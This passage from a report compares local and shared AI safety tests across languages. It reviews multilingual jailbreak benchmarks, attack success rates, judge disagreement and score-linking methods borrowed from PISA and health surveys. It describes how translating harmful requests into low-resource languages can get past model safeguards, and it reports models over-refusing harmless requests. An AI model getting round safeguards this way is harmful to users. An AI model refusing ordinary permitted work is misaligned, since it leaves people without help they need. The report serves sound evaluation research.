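A model can fail a local test because it understands the language poorly, because it lacks or ignores local knowledge, or because its developer never considered the threat. Each cause calls for a different kind of test. Translated prompts are enough to reveal a poor understanding of the language.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) measured how much language alone can change a model's behaviour. Researchers with regional expertise wrote 500 English prompts, most about South Asian concerns such as caste, religion and health rumours, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. Ten models answered, and GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A model's replies to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 percent of the time.

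That figure sounds worse than it is, because one differing reply out of twelve counts as disagreement. If each reply independently had an 84 percent chance of getting the usual label, all twelve would match only about 12 percent of the time. A change from a safe answer to a refusal also counts, although neither is harmful. On a looser measure, 63.3 percent of the prompts labelled harmful in English got a harmful label in most of the other languages.

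The inconsistency can still hurt users. Models refused or replied ambiguously more often in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi than in Hindi and Marathi. One small model, Mistral 7B, refused 61.6 percent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. If the district's assistant refused ordinary fever questions that often, health workers would soon stop asking it questions.

A low attack success rate can also hide poor understanding. An extreme case in *XL-SafetyBench* is CroissantLLM, a small French model that gave in to only 8.0 percent of attacks. But 62.9 percent of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and it scored 21.6 percent on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score 25 percent. Of seven local models with low attack success rates, four gave more of these useless replies than proper refusals. The other three refused properly more often than they failed to engage, so a low rate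 isn't always a sign of confusion.

Neuwinger and colleagues report that their safety training cut one model's attack success rate on translated Amharic prompts from 31.8 to 1.3 percent but raised another's from 5.8 to 23.1 percent. The second model may likewise have seemed safe at first because it could say little in Amharic, harmful or otherwise.

Switching away from English is a less reliable way to get unsafe replies from more capable models. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three frontier models of late 2025 on 60 requests based on Nigerian threats, in English and Hausa and in four framings. GPT-5.1 gave safe replies 45.4 percent of the time in English but 30.8 percent in Hausa. Claude Opus 4.5 was safe more often in Hausa (44.6 percent, compared with 37.1 in English), as was Gemini 3 Pro (27.9 compared with 25.4), though with so few requests these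 two differences could be chance. *TukaBench* also found that switching from English to an African language had no consistent effect.

A model can have a good command of a language and still be unsafe. In *XL-SafetyBench*, A.X-K1, a large Korean model, scored 82.4 percent on the knowledge test in Korean, close to GPT-5.4's 84.6 percent. But attacks against A.X-K1 succeeded 90.0 percent of the time, twice as often as against GPT-5.4.

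### When the model lacks local knowledge, or doesn't use it

A model may understand every word of a question and still miss why the answer could cause trouble. The second part of *XL-SafetyBench* measures this. For each country, the team chose 20 customs, taboos or laws that an outsider might break by accident. For each one, it wrote a direct question and five everyday tasks in which the problem is only a passing detail. In one French example, someone plans to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you present, although the French associate them with death.

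The ten leading models identified the problem in 83.2 percent of the direct questions but in only 49.9 percent of the everyday tasks. Grok 4.20's rate fell from 83.9 to 25.4 percent. The everyday tasks were longer and involved a request for something else, which probably made the problem easier to overlook. Much of the failure therefore came from not applying relevant knowledge rather than from lacking it.

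If a local team only quizzes an assistant on local facts, it can miss cases where the assistant answers direct questions correctly but fails to apply the same facts elsewhere. For example, a health office's assistant might answer correctly when asked whether a certain herbal remedy is dangerous for infants. But it might not warn a worker who mentions, in the middle of a long message about fever, that the grandmother has already given the child that remedy.

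The language of the prompt made little difference to this kind of awareness. Across seven countries, the models noticed about 47.5 percent of the problems on average, whether the prompt was in English or the local language. English worked slightly better in Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and slightly worse in Spain, France and Germany. The benchmark paper suggests that much of the writing about non-European customs may be in English, but it treats this explanation as tentative because the differences are small.

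A model that resists attacks better isn't always more culturally aware, so an organisation that cares about both would have to test for both. Attacks succeeded 2.8 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 43.4 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini noticed more of the cultural problems (76.1 percent compared with 68.2 percent). Across all ten models, the more resistant ones tended to be more aware, but three open models account for most of that pattern. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

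### When nobody has listed the threat

*Pluralis v0.1* aims to find hazards that global lists leave out. Experts in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan chose hazards from their own countries' laws, religions and customs. Native speakers later adapted the wording to each language, but the English originals already contained these local hazards. The resulting set has 6,448 prompts, each made of a short text and a picture.

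Most of the texts follow the template "Should I ...?", and some begin "I am going to ...". Neither the text nor the picture is alarming on its own. For example, a question about packing the pictured object becomes a legal problem if the object is an e-cigarette and the traveller is going to Singapore. Every country uses the same templates but fills them with its own hazards, and less than 1 percent of the text-picture pairs appear in more than one country.

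This consistency is a drawback because people rarely phrase their questions so neatly. The Korean team also wrote versions set in realistic Korean situations, which it thought would bring out the hazards more naturally. According to the benchmark paper, the templates may understate failures in ordinary conversation, where people hint at what they mean or mix languages.

Each reply gets separate judgments for safety and cultural appropriateness. Giving a clock as a present is physically harmless, but "giving a clock" in Chinese sounds like attending a funeral, so a reply that encourages it is safe but inappropriate. This distinction would have helped with some of the harms that students in Ghana and India reported, such as the lizard in the house. It lets a local team record an offence against custom without ranking it on the same scale as a poisoning.

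In all 42 combinations of model, country and language, inappropriate replies were more common than unsafe ones, but the exact rates are unreliable. For models that rarely fail, the automatic judge missed about two-thirds of the violations that people found. Human raters also agreed only moderately with each other in India, Pakistan and Taiwan, though their agreement was very high in Bangladesh and Singapore. The Singapore panel included Malay and Tamil speakers but no Chinese group.

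Some of the hazards fit categories already on global lists, which lack only the local example. In one test, a user showed three leading commercial models a picture of camphor cubes, which are poisonous, and asked in Tamil whether they were edible. All three models mistook the cubes for sugar. Any global list would include dangerous advice, but a tester in California might not think of camphor.

Other hazards exist only under a particular law or custom, so a translated or adapted global list would rarely include them. These hazards are the strongest reason to choose threats locally. Pluralis has much more hate speech and non-violent crime in its mix of hazards than MSTS, a global test that uses the same templates. But it leaves a matched comparison of the results for later, so it doesn't show how many failures a global default would miss.

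Even threats that usually appear on global lists can have local versions. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) adapts tests about national security and public safety to South Korea. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic that is close to the limit of what a model should answer, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. *ThaiSafetyBench* has no harmless requests, so a model that refused all 1,954 prompts would get a perfect score.

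### What these studies leave open

The studies differ in what they call local, and few of them include recent frontier models:

| Study | Source of the threats | Newest models tested | Local and translated prompts compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues (paired prompts) | English test sets, with local details added | Small open models from 2025 or earlier | Yes, in pairs |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Half shared, half chosen for each country | Frontier models of early 2026 | No |
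| *Pluralis v0.1* | Chosen by experts in each country | Three unnamed open models, with examples from three commercial ones | No |
| Ukarapol and colleagues | Half translated, half Thai | Frontier models of 2025 | Yes, but not in pairs |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Chosen for South Asia, then translated | Models from 2025 or earlier | No |
| Said and Sani | Chosen for Nigeria | Frontier models of late 2025 | No |

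Only *XL-SafetyBench* tested named frontier models released in 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. None of these studies repeated the paired experiment on a frontier model. The effect might be smaller in a model that resists 97 percent of attacks. It might also be larger, since Gemma had the lowest failure rates on translated prompts in all four languages and the largest average rise when the prompts were adapted.

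Like the exercises in Asia and Africa, these studies don't start from the threat profile of one deployment, so none could include a threat like the phone line that drops halfway through an answer. That failure involves the network and the worker as well as the model, and written prompts can't reproduce it.

None of these studies compares two whole test plans either. To do that, a team would give equal budgets to testers with a global list and testers with a local one, then count the serious problems each group found. A higher attack success rate doesn't necessarily reveal a new problem. A developer who sees a model fail 29 percent of translated Korean prompts already knows it needs work, and learning that the true figure is nearer 38 percent may not change what the developer does. The reversal between Gemma and Qwen is better evidence that local tests can affect a decision.

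None of the studies links test results to harm among users, which is the most serious gap. Most of them measure replies to people with bad intentions, who may be rare in a particular service. Suppose ten people a year ask a health assistant for help with fraud, and 10,000 ask what dose of a medicine to give a child. A rise of nine percentage points in the success rate of fraud requests would add about one harmful reply a year, while a rise of one point in the rate of wrong doses would add 100.

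## What is lost when each place tests for different things?

When each place chooses which threats to test for, people can no longer compare scores between places. How much this matters depends on who wants to compare what.

### Three kinds of comparison

A health office choosing an assistant compares models for use in one place, so it can use any test as long as it gives every model the same one. Local tests still allow this comparison and may even improve it, as when the adapted Korean prompts reversed the ranking of Gemma and Qwen.

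A developer or regulator may instead want to know where a model is least safe. Suppose one district tests the model for wrong doses and another tests it for help with fraud. A higher failure rate in the first district could mean that the model works less well there or that the test is harder. Shared tests have revealed patterns that separate tests would have hidden. For example, in a review of multilingual safety research, Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark on which safety scores were 55.85 percent in Chinese and 46.15 percent in Swahili.

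The third comparison, over time, needs a test that stays the same. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) could compare new models with GPT-3.5 because earlier researchers had tested GPT-3.5 on the same set of prompts, MultiJail. GPT-3.5 had given harmful replies to 83.49 percent of the prompts in Kiswahili, while the worst of the new models did so for 13.0 percent. This suggests real progress, if the researchers attacked the models the same way both times.

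An office can compare its local test results over time only until it revises its threat profile. If the failure rate falls from 6 to 4 percent in a year when the office replaces half its tests, the model may have improved or the new tests may be easier. The office could avoid this problem by never changing its tests, but it would then miss new threats.

### How the mix of threats can reverse a ranking

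Suppose two regions want to choose between models X and Y, and both run the same two tests. Model X fails 2 percent of the fraud tests and 10 percent of the medical tests. Model Y fails 8 percent of the fraud tests and 4 percent of the medical tests. Each region combines the results into one score, with weights from its own threat profile:

| Weight on fraud / medical advice | Model X | Model Y | Safer choice |
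|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 6.0% | 6.0% | Tie |
| 80 / 20 | 3.6% | 7.2% | X |
| 20 / 80 | 8.4% | 4.8% | Y |

A region with a lot of mobile-money fraud might use the 80/20 weights and choose X, while one that mainly wants medical advice might use the 20/80 weights and choose Y. Both choices are sensible, and a single international ranking would mislead at least one region.

Model X behaves identically in both regions, but it scores 3.6 percent in one and 8.4 percent in the other because the regions weight the tests differently. Anyone who compares the two scores could think the model is less than half as safe in the second region. If the regions publish the result of each test as well as the total, readers can see why the scores differ and recalculate them with other weights. They can't do this if each region runs only the test for its own main threat.

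Changing the weights doesn't always change which model ranks as safer. If Y failed 12 percent of the medical tests instead of 4, X would be safer with any weights. Rankings therefore reverse less often when models that resist one kind of harm also tend to resist others.

### When the same test measures different things

Even a shared test may not give comparable scores. Imagine two pupils who are equally good at arithmetic. One takes an exam in English, and the other takes a translation that mistakenly says "add" instead of "subtract". The second pupil will get a lower mark because of the translation error. A test has *measurement invariance* if people of equal ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to or version they take. For an AI safety test in two languages, this means that a difference in scores reflects a difference in the model's safety, not in the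 prompts or the marking.

AI safety institutes have tried to build shared tests across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes an exercise that Singapore led for an international network of institutes and government offices. The team started with up to 699 English prompts, many from AILuminate, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's instructions. The institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages, had native speakers check the translations, and gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An automated judge and human annotators then assessed whether each reply was acceptable.

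On average, people accepted 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English. But the automated judge disagreed with the human annotators far more often in some languages than in others:

| Language | Share of replies on which the judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
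| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The automated judge accepted the reply because it contained warnings, but the annotator thought its detail encouraged the user to go ahead. If most disagreements in Japanese were of this kind, switching from human to automated judging could change a model's Japanese score by more than the 11-point gap between the two models. Vij and colleagues avoided this by using the human verdicts for their published scores.

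Human judgments also depend on the place. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired under Canadian law. The wording of refusals also varies by language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided blunt refusals, so a program that counted phrases such as "I can't help with that" would probably miss many refusals in those languages.

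Threats that seem universal can have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief about weapons and cyberattacks, notes that what counts as meaningful help to an attacker depends partly on regional context and local regulations.

Most results in the exercise came from one run per language, and there were few annotators, so Vij and colleagues treat the findings as indicative. They also report that more than 80 percent of the differences between English and other languages came from real differences in the replies. Shared tests can therefore detect real differences, but the scores are too rough for small gaps to mean much.

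The institutes' next exercise tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used two automated judges instead of one and asked annotators to record more about each reply. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks in the shared set. A threat from one country can thus be added to everyone's test without making the scores less comparable.

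The agent exercise also shows how much a test result depends on the definition of a pass. An agent that couldn't use its tools failed some of the harmless tasks, so poor language skills could lower its score. With a simple attack success rate, the same weakness can make a model look safer. Two accurate reports on one model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its safety in Telugu.

Automated judges can also give different verdicts on the same answer once it is translated. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared judgments of whether answers were harmful before and after machine translation. The verdict stayed the same 94.7 percent of the time for requests in Haitian Creole, but only 72.4 percent of the time for requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language. For Igbo, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 46.6 to 57.1 percent.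 A regulator comparing two countries could mistake a change like this for a difference in safety.

### Rankings that change when no answer does

How researchers calculate a score can also change a ranking. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, which have relatively little digital text for training models. To measure how often translating a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards, he counted failures only among requests that had received safe replies in English. The average rate ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 percent.

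Migone calculated the rate from the same replies in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 harmful requests, model X handles 90 safely in English, but 27 of those 90 (30 percent) succeed after translation. Model Y handles only 50 safely in English, and 14 of those (28 percent) succeed after translation, so Y looks slightly safer. But suppose the comparison covers only the 50 requests that both models handled safely in English, and 10 of these succeed against X after translation. X's rate is then 20 percent, while Y's is still 28 percent. X's rate was higher in the first comparison because it included 40 harder requests that Y had already failed in English.

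The rankings may still have some value despite Migone's result. When two neighbouring models swap places, both change rank, so small differences between models could produce many changes. But a ministry shouldn't choose a model just because it came third rather than fifth.

Tests of political leaning show a similar problem. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' positions on economic and social scales. When the language changed from English, 40 to 50 percent of model pairs changed order, close to the 50 percent expected from random ordering. Some of these models had nearly equal positions, so some reversals may be noise, but several appeared in both an official and a machine translation of the questionnaire.

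Cultural content can affect rankings too. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Annotators reviewed 2,850 of its questions and found that 28 percent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, most often a Western one. The team also ranked 14 models on translated versions of the exam. Compared with the ranking on all the reviewed questions, models' positions shifted by an average of 7.3 places on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.7 on the others.

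These shifts are probably smaller than they sound. Even completely reversing the ranking of 14 models would move each model only 7 places on average, so the figure of 7.3 is probably the total for all 14 models in a typical language, or about half a place per model. The culturally sensitive questions were also fewer and included little science, which could explain some of the movement. MMLU tests knowledge rather than safety, so this is only indirect evidence that a local safety test would rank models differently.

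### Separating the model from the test

Educational testers have long had to compare pupils who took different versions of an exam. They often use *item response theory*, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI safety in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They gave MultiJail's 315 prompts, in ten languages, to 61 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how much randomness it uses. They ran each prompt ten times and collected 1.9 million replies.

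The probability that a model replies safely to a prompt in a given language is

P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | The model | How safe the model is overall |
| *δ* | The model in one language | How much safer it is in that language than in English |
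| *β* | The prompt | How hard it is to reply safely to the prompt in English |
| *γ* | The language | How much harder the language makes safe replies in general |
| *τ* | The prompt in one language | Any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| *α* | The prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero there. Suppose *α* is 1, *β* is 0 and a model's *θ* is 2. The model replies safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88 percent. In a language with a *γ* of 0.5, the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 82 percent. If a bad translation also gives this prompt a *τ* of 1.5, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50 percent. A plain attack success rate would count all the unsafe replies as the model's failures, even those caused by the bad translation.

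In the equation, if two districts test a model with different prompts, a low score in one could come from harder prompts (a high *β*) or from a real weakness in the local language (a negative *δ*). One model's scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues could tell them apart because every language had versions of the same prompts. They also needed anchor items, which are prompts that work almost equally well in all languages, to put the scores on one scale.

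They found faults in the test itself. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned drugging a drink into stealing it. Native speakers who reviewed 945 translated prompts found notable or worse problems in 11 percent. But overall translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in *τ*, so bad translations seem to cause a few extreme results rather than a general drop in safety.

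### Two findings that favour common tests

Zhang and colleagues found that safety was mainly one-dimensional, meaning that models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused others too. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden traits behind many results. The main trait was 7.37 times as strong as the next, and the usual minimum for treating a test as one-dimensional is 3. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, so the support was borderline.

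If safety is one-dimensional, reversals like the one between models X and Y should be uncommon for deliberate misuse. A region could then learn much of what it needs to know about which model is more likely to refuse from a common test, even one that left out the region's own threats. Local tests would also do less damage to comparability, because models should rank in a similar order on different sets of threats. *XL-SafetyBench* found similar rankings for its shared and country-specific harms.

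But these tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that is good at refusing may still make many mistakes, such as giving a wrong dose or breaking off an answer halfway. In the example of X and Y, one test concerns fraud and the other medical advice, so the finding gives little reason to expect the models to rank in the same order on both.

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 of Claude. Grok gave harmful replies 22.0 percent of the time in English but only 12.3 percent in Bengali. Poor comprehension can't explain much of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues found signs of confusion in just 2.2 percent of Grok's replies. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English.

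A team in Bangladesh that tested Grok only in Bengali would not have learned this. It might have spent most of its budget on the local language, expecting weaker safeguards there, and missed a larger problem for users who write in English. A developer who saw only separate local tests wouldn't have seen the pattern either. Vij and colleagues also found an unexpected weakness in English. On privacy, one model's rate of acceptable replies was about 8 points lower in English than in the best other language, and the other model's was 14 points lower.

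Another team got a different result with the same prompt set. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found English safest for every model it tested, including one from DeepSeek, although the differences between languages for individual models could have been due to chance. The teams may have used different versions, settings or judges. Sharing prompts is therefore not enough to make results agree, but it does make the conflict visible so that somebody can investigate it.

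Common tests can also help places that have no testers. Zhang and colleagues removed one language at a time from their data and predicted its results from the others. Given one safe reply and one unsafe reply in the missing language, their predictive model gave the safe one a higher probability about 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This worked because much of a prompt's difficulty and an AI model's safety carried over from the other languages. Unrelated local tests would provide a much weaker basis for such predictions.

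### The practical costs

Separate tests duplicate work. Suppose writing and checking a test takes 30 days of staff time, and running it takes one day in each district. Twenty districts that share a test need 50 days in all, while twenty that each write their own need 620. The extra work may be worthwhile if the districts face different threats, but much of it is wasted if half of them write nearly the same test.

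Rare failures also become harder to find. An office that runs 100 prompts will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000, but if ten offices each run a different set of 100 prompts from a shared test, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will find it. They can also combine their results to estimate the failure rate more accurately, but only if they are all testing for the same thing.

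With many local tests, developers could choose to advertise only their best results. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5 percent on each of 20 local tests, and each test has 200 prompts. There is a 72 percent chance that at least one of the 20 results will be 2.5 percent or lower by luck, and the developer could truthfully advertise that result. If some tests were also easier than others, the best result would look even better. A single common test prevents this kind of selection, though developers may train their models to do well on it. Regulators could also require developers to publish every local result.

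Regulators would lose the most. An authority that receives a fraud score from a bank, a dosing score from a clinic and a privacy score from a school can't tell which to inspect first. It also can't easily reuse a neighbouring country's results. Certificates like those for European banks' threat-led tests wouldn't solve this, because they contain no score for comparing the safety of two AI models. Countries with no evaluators of their own depend most on results from elsewhere, so they have the most to lose if those results concern threats they don't face.

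### Did the same score ever mean the same safety?

Supporters of local tests can reply that much of this comparability never existed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements. Evidence from shared tests supports this argument, since translations, judges, laws and methods of calculation can all change the same model's score.

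MultiJail's prompts may not measure safety well. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate all 315, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. Refusing to answer counts as safe, even though it leaves someone without the help they needed.

A single combined score can also make two models with opposite faults look equally safe. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two models on the same translated prompts. One wrongly refused 6.4 percent of harmless requests in English but between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages. The other model's main problem was failing to refuse harmful requests. A clinic and a police force would probably prefer different models.

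Even a perfect test of an AI system would not measure how often people catch its mistakes. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 dosing questions a year in each of two districts, and 2 percent of its answers are wrong in both. In one district, pharmacists catch nine out of ten mistakes, so 20 wrong doses reach patients. In the other, nobody checks, so all 200 do. The failure rates are comparable, but they don't show that the second district suffers ten times the harm.

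This reply is a persuasive argument against treating a shared score as proof that a model is safe everywhere, but a weaker one for giving up shared tests, because many of their faults were found only through comparison. Zhang and colleagues could trace the "warm a car" mistake because they had the English original and the results for the same prompt in nine other languages. If each district writes its own prompts, a badly worded one may look like a weakness in the model.

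## Can tests be both local and comparable?

Health surveys, school tests and computer security certificates have to suit countries with different needs, but people in one country also want to use results from another. Their designers have settled on several compromises that could work for AI safety tests.

### A common core with local additions

A *common core* is a set of tests that every place runs in the same form, alongside its own tests. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which began in the 1980s and have covered almost 100 countries, use this design. The DHS Program's *DHS Model Questionnaires* describes core questionnaires for households, women and men, and a fourth for measurements such as weight and anaemia. Countries can add optional modules on subjects such as domestic violence or mental health, and those that add the same module can compare the results. They typically add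 their own questions too. According to the DHS Program's *Current and Previous Versions of Questionnaires and Modules*, the programme usually asks a country to adopt the whole model questionnaire but lets it delete questions that aren't relevant there.

Many DHS modules have moved into the core over the years. Women's status, for example, was once an optional module and is now a topic in the core questionnaire for women. A threat to AI systems could move into a common core in the same way if several districts had each found it. But every such change makes comparison over time harder, and the DHS core now differs substantially from the first version.

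The shared part of the programme has proved fragile. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the US government ended a $236.8 million contract in early 2025, which halted more than two dozen surveys. The programme has also paused its five-year process for revising the core.

PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) separates the surveys from the platform of standards, quality checks and archives that makes them comparable. Governments and many donors pay for surveys, but the platform depends on the Gates Foundation, whose grant ends in 2028, and a few other funders. A common core for AI tests could likewise lose its funder while each place kept paying for its own tests. The core would also go out of date faster than survey questions about births and vaccinations.

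People disagree about who should control the surveys' content. *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) argues that a programme run by an American company, largely with American money, didn't always represent poorer countries' interests, and that countries should have more control. Many countries, for example, need data on adults past childbearing age, whom the surveys have mostly left out. But PRB reports that when researchers surveyed people who use the data, internationally comparable indicators were among the things they valued most, and country ownership was not a top priority. A regulator and a health office might disagree about an AI safety test for the same reason.

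The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD runs to compare 15-year-olds' skills, keeps tighter control. Its 2025 core is a two-hour test of science, reading, mathematics and learning with digital tools. Countries can add options from a short list, such as a test of English, but international contractors develop these too. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* rule out letting countries develop their own solutions and harmonising them later, because the timetable and budget are too tight. A programme that let districts write their own tests and tried to make the results comparable afterwards could face the same constraints.

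Only the 38 OECD members, Brazil and Thailand set PISA's policy priorities, although many more countries take part. National experts also review the questions. In 2022, experts from 68 national centres rated an average of 81 percent of the mathematics questions as highly relevant to preparing students for life, and 2 percent as not relevant. But they were rating existing questions, so their ratings can't show which important skills were left out. Asking health workers to approve a global list of threats would likewise not show which important threats were missing.

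The United States also deletes items from PISA's background questionnaires if they are problematic or irrelevant there, according to NCES's *Program for International Student Assessment 2025 (PISA 2025) Main Study* (2023). For a separate version of the test, the OECD's *Technical Standards for PISA for Development* start from the 2018 standards and mark each change, to keep the results comparable with PISA's.

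### Anchor items

Analysts can use anchor items to link scores from places whose tests otherwise differ, as PISA does for countries. The OECD's *Annex A6. Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* reports how well the 2022 links worked for 125 groups of students, defined by country and language. In 115 of these groups, more than 85 percent of the mathematics questions worked well enough to have the same settings as in other countries.

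The worst case was reading in Viet Nam, where 34 of 87 questions needed settings of their own, and the OECD could not establish a strong link to the international scale. The OECD normally keeps such questions because they still help measure students within the country, but it stops using them for international comparison. Some can still link a country's results to its own earlier ones. Repeated questions allow PISA to track changes, such as the worldwide fall in reading performance in the 2025 round that Schwartz (2026) reports in *3 Takeaways From the Latest PISA Test of Reading, Math, and Science*.

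Suppose places A and B test the same AI model. They share some anchors, and B also has its own tests. Analysts convert each failure rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because subtracting percentage points could produce a rate below zero:

| Tests | Failure rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors in A | 10% | −2.20 |
| Anchors in B | 20% | −1.39 |
| B's own tests | 30% | −0.85 |
| B's own tests, on A's scale | 16% | −1.66 |

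The log-odds of failure on the anchors are 0.81 higher in B than in A. Subtracting 0.81 from the log-odds for B's own tests gives −1.66, which converts to 16 percent. This estimates how often the model would fail B's tests under A's conditions.

Whether 16 percent is right depends on why the anchors gave different results. If B's judges are stricter about every reply, the adjustment correctly removes the effect of their strictness. But if the anchors were badly translated for B, while native speakers wrote B's own tests, the bad translations affect only the anchor results. The true figure for B's tests is then still 30 percent, and the adjustment makes the model look almost twice as safe as it is.

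The model may also really be more dangerous in B, perhaps because its safeguards are weaker in the local language. In that case, people in B do face the 30 percent failure rate, and the adjustment hides the difference that a regulator most needs to see. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the two places could check the translations and have the same bilingual judges mark the anchors from both. They should also publish the unadjusted figure.

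A short list of anchors gives a very rough adjustment. With 40 anchors, the model would fail four in A and eight in B, and the 95 percent interval for the adjusted figure would run from about 5 to 41 percent. Zhang and colleagues also used 40 anchors, but they had far more replies to each one.

To choose the anchor prompts, the researchers first dropped the MultiJail prompts that nearly every model configuration, or almost none, handled safely. Then they kept the 40 that behaved most alike in English and the other languages. They describe this method as a heuristic that finds relatively stable anchors, not perfect ones. Many of the remaining prompts would have been poor anchors. Even after allowing for the general effect of the language, 44 percent were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English, and 34 percent in Swahili.

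It is hard to guess which prompts will stay comparable across languages. The prompts with the largest unexplained difficulty in other languages were more often about theft, property crime and weapons, even though discrimination might seem to depend most on culture. Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme results and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers, for example. Testers therefore need to try out their anchor prompts before relying on them.

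### A shared method with different content

Places can also share a test method but choose the content separately, as they partly did in Singapore's red-teaming challenges. MLCommons is developing a benchmark with a shared framework, within which regional partners decide what counts as an appropriate answer in their own culture. By March 2026, the benchmark had more than 7,000 prompts from four places, and MLCommons planned to cover at least six regions of East and South Asia. The partners include universities, companies and government bodies in India, South Korea and Singapore. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* says the benchmark's 12 hazard categories are being adapted for each region as well as translated.

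This gives local experts more control than a common core does, but failure rates from different places can no longer be compared directly. If Korean partners reject replies that lack a warning and Indian partners accept them, the same model will look worse in Korea. Rankings within each country can still be informative. A developer whose model ranks first in one country and last in another has good reason to investigate.

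The network of AI safety institutes has also concentrated on methods. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the main purpose of the joint tests of AI agents was to improve testing, not to rank models. Nine governments or institutions took part, and Kenya was the only African participant. A method that works in all nine could save a new institute years of trial and error, but the institute would still have to decide which threats to test.

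### Results by threat, with the weights

A region can make its results more useful to others by publishing the failure rate for each threat and the weight it gives that threat. The regional phone service described earlier gave wrong doses half the total weight. A neighbouring region with a serious fraud problem could apply its own weights to the same results (all figures invented):

| Threat | Failure rate | Region's weight | Neighbour's weight |
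|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a weapon | 1% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Wrong dose | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| Help with fraud | 8% | 12.5% | 60% |
| Incitement | 2% | 25% | 10% |
| **Weighted score** | | **3.6%** | **5.9%** |

The neighbour gets a useful first estimate without running a test. Publishing the weights also helps readers compare scores over time. If the region's score rose from 3.6 to 5.9 percent because it had adopted the neighbour's weights, readers could see that the model had not changed.

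But if bad advice about pesticides made up 30 percent of the neighbour's threat profile, the published results would cover only the other 70 percent. The region's fraud tests might also not suit the neighbour's language or payment system. The region should publish the number of attempts along with the failure rate, since a rate of 8 percent could mean 2 failures in 25 attempts or 40 in 500.

The main drawback is losing the single headline figure that busy buyers like. *XL-SafetyBench* made a similar trade-off by keeping its scores for resisting attacks and for cultural awareness separate.

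### Certificates based on stated threats

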